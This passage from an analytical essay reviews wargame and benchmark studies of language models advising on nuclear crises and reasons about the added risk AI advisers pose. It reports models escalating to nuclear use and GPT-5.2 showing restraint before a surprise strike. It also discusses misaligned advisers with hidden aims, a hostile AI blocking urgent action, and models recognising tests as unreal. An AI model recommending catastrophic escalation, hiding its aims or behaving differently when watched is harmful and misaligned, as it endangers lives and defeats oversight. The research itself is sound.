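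No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of its games without one, where it lost to both other models. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted from this restraint that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear strike.

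The game's rules account for some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a player who gained enough won outright, so conceding usually meant losing. The models also played leaders whom Payne had described in advance, one as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Nobody ran the same game with human players, so it is not fair to compare the 95% figure with the absence of nuclear war in real crises. Payne also suggests that the human taboo against using nuclear weapons might break under enough pressure.

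League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found a very different result. In their game, two nuclear powers with a border dispute could make any move and set their own aims. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. The study ran each version only a few times, so it cannot show whether the goal caused the escalation, but it is a good reason not to treat Payne's 95% as a fixed trait of AI.

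Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training texts. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter enemies. Officials' private doubts rarely appear in the texts. Human players can draw on moral judgment. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) finds moments of it among the people who played the RAND Corporation's nuclear wargames in the 1950s, many of whom had lived through the Second World War.

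Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current situation. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An adviser with that tendency would be least useful in an unprecedented crisis.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to ordinary advice. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but recommended actual use in less than 2%.

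All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, so a leader who asked once could get either by chance. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often. On average, the models recommended nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in military doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

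Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another just as much. Still, their results are a strong argument against acting on a single answer from a model in a crisis. Like the wargames, the results do not show what a leader would do with the advice, and Kennedy, for example, heard confident recommendations to attack and did not follow them.

### What each view assumes about *a*

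The view that AI replaces an existing risk holds only if *a* is smaller than roughly *rh*, so its supporters have to estimate *a*. The gradual handover that Bentham's Bulldog proposes would help only with dangers that show up in small decisions first. GPT-5.2's 18 quiet turns show that a model can behave very differently once the situation changes, even without a long-term plan to deceive anyone.

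People who think AI adds a new kind of risk expect *a* to come mainly from hidden aims, shared mistakes and the loss of officials who might refuse an order. Greater accuracy could increase *a*, because more governments would depend on a more accurate adviser. People who hold this view can accept every good forecasting result and still think *a* is above 3.6%. But they cannot show that it is, and if they are wrong, refusing AI advice leaves *h* higher than it needs to be.

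On the third view, *a* is partly a matter of choice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose full reliance on AI would halve a 7% risk but add a new risk of 5%. The total would rise to 8.3%. Now suppose governments let AI warn them of dangers and block irreversible actions, but never authorise such actions by itself. If that kept half the benefit and cut the new risk to 0.5%, the total would fall to 5.7%. But sometimes the fatal mistake is to do nothing, and under this rule a hostile AI could block the response to an engineered pandemic.

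Observation alone could not show which view is right in time to be useful. People would need to depend on AI for about 82 centuries without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that *a* is below 3.6% per century. Good answers about elections, diagnoses and hurricanes cannot replace that record, because a misaligned adviser could give them too, and people would survive a shared mistake on these questions and could correct it. Such answers are better evidence about *r*.

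Researchers can run thousands of simulated crises in a day. But the results change with the deadline, the goal and the language of the question, and a capable model may recognise that the crisis is not real. Evidence about *a* would have to come from other methods, such as examining what goes on inside the models and testing how often this reveals hidden aims that researchers have planted.
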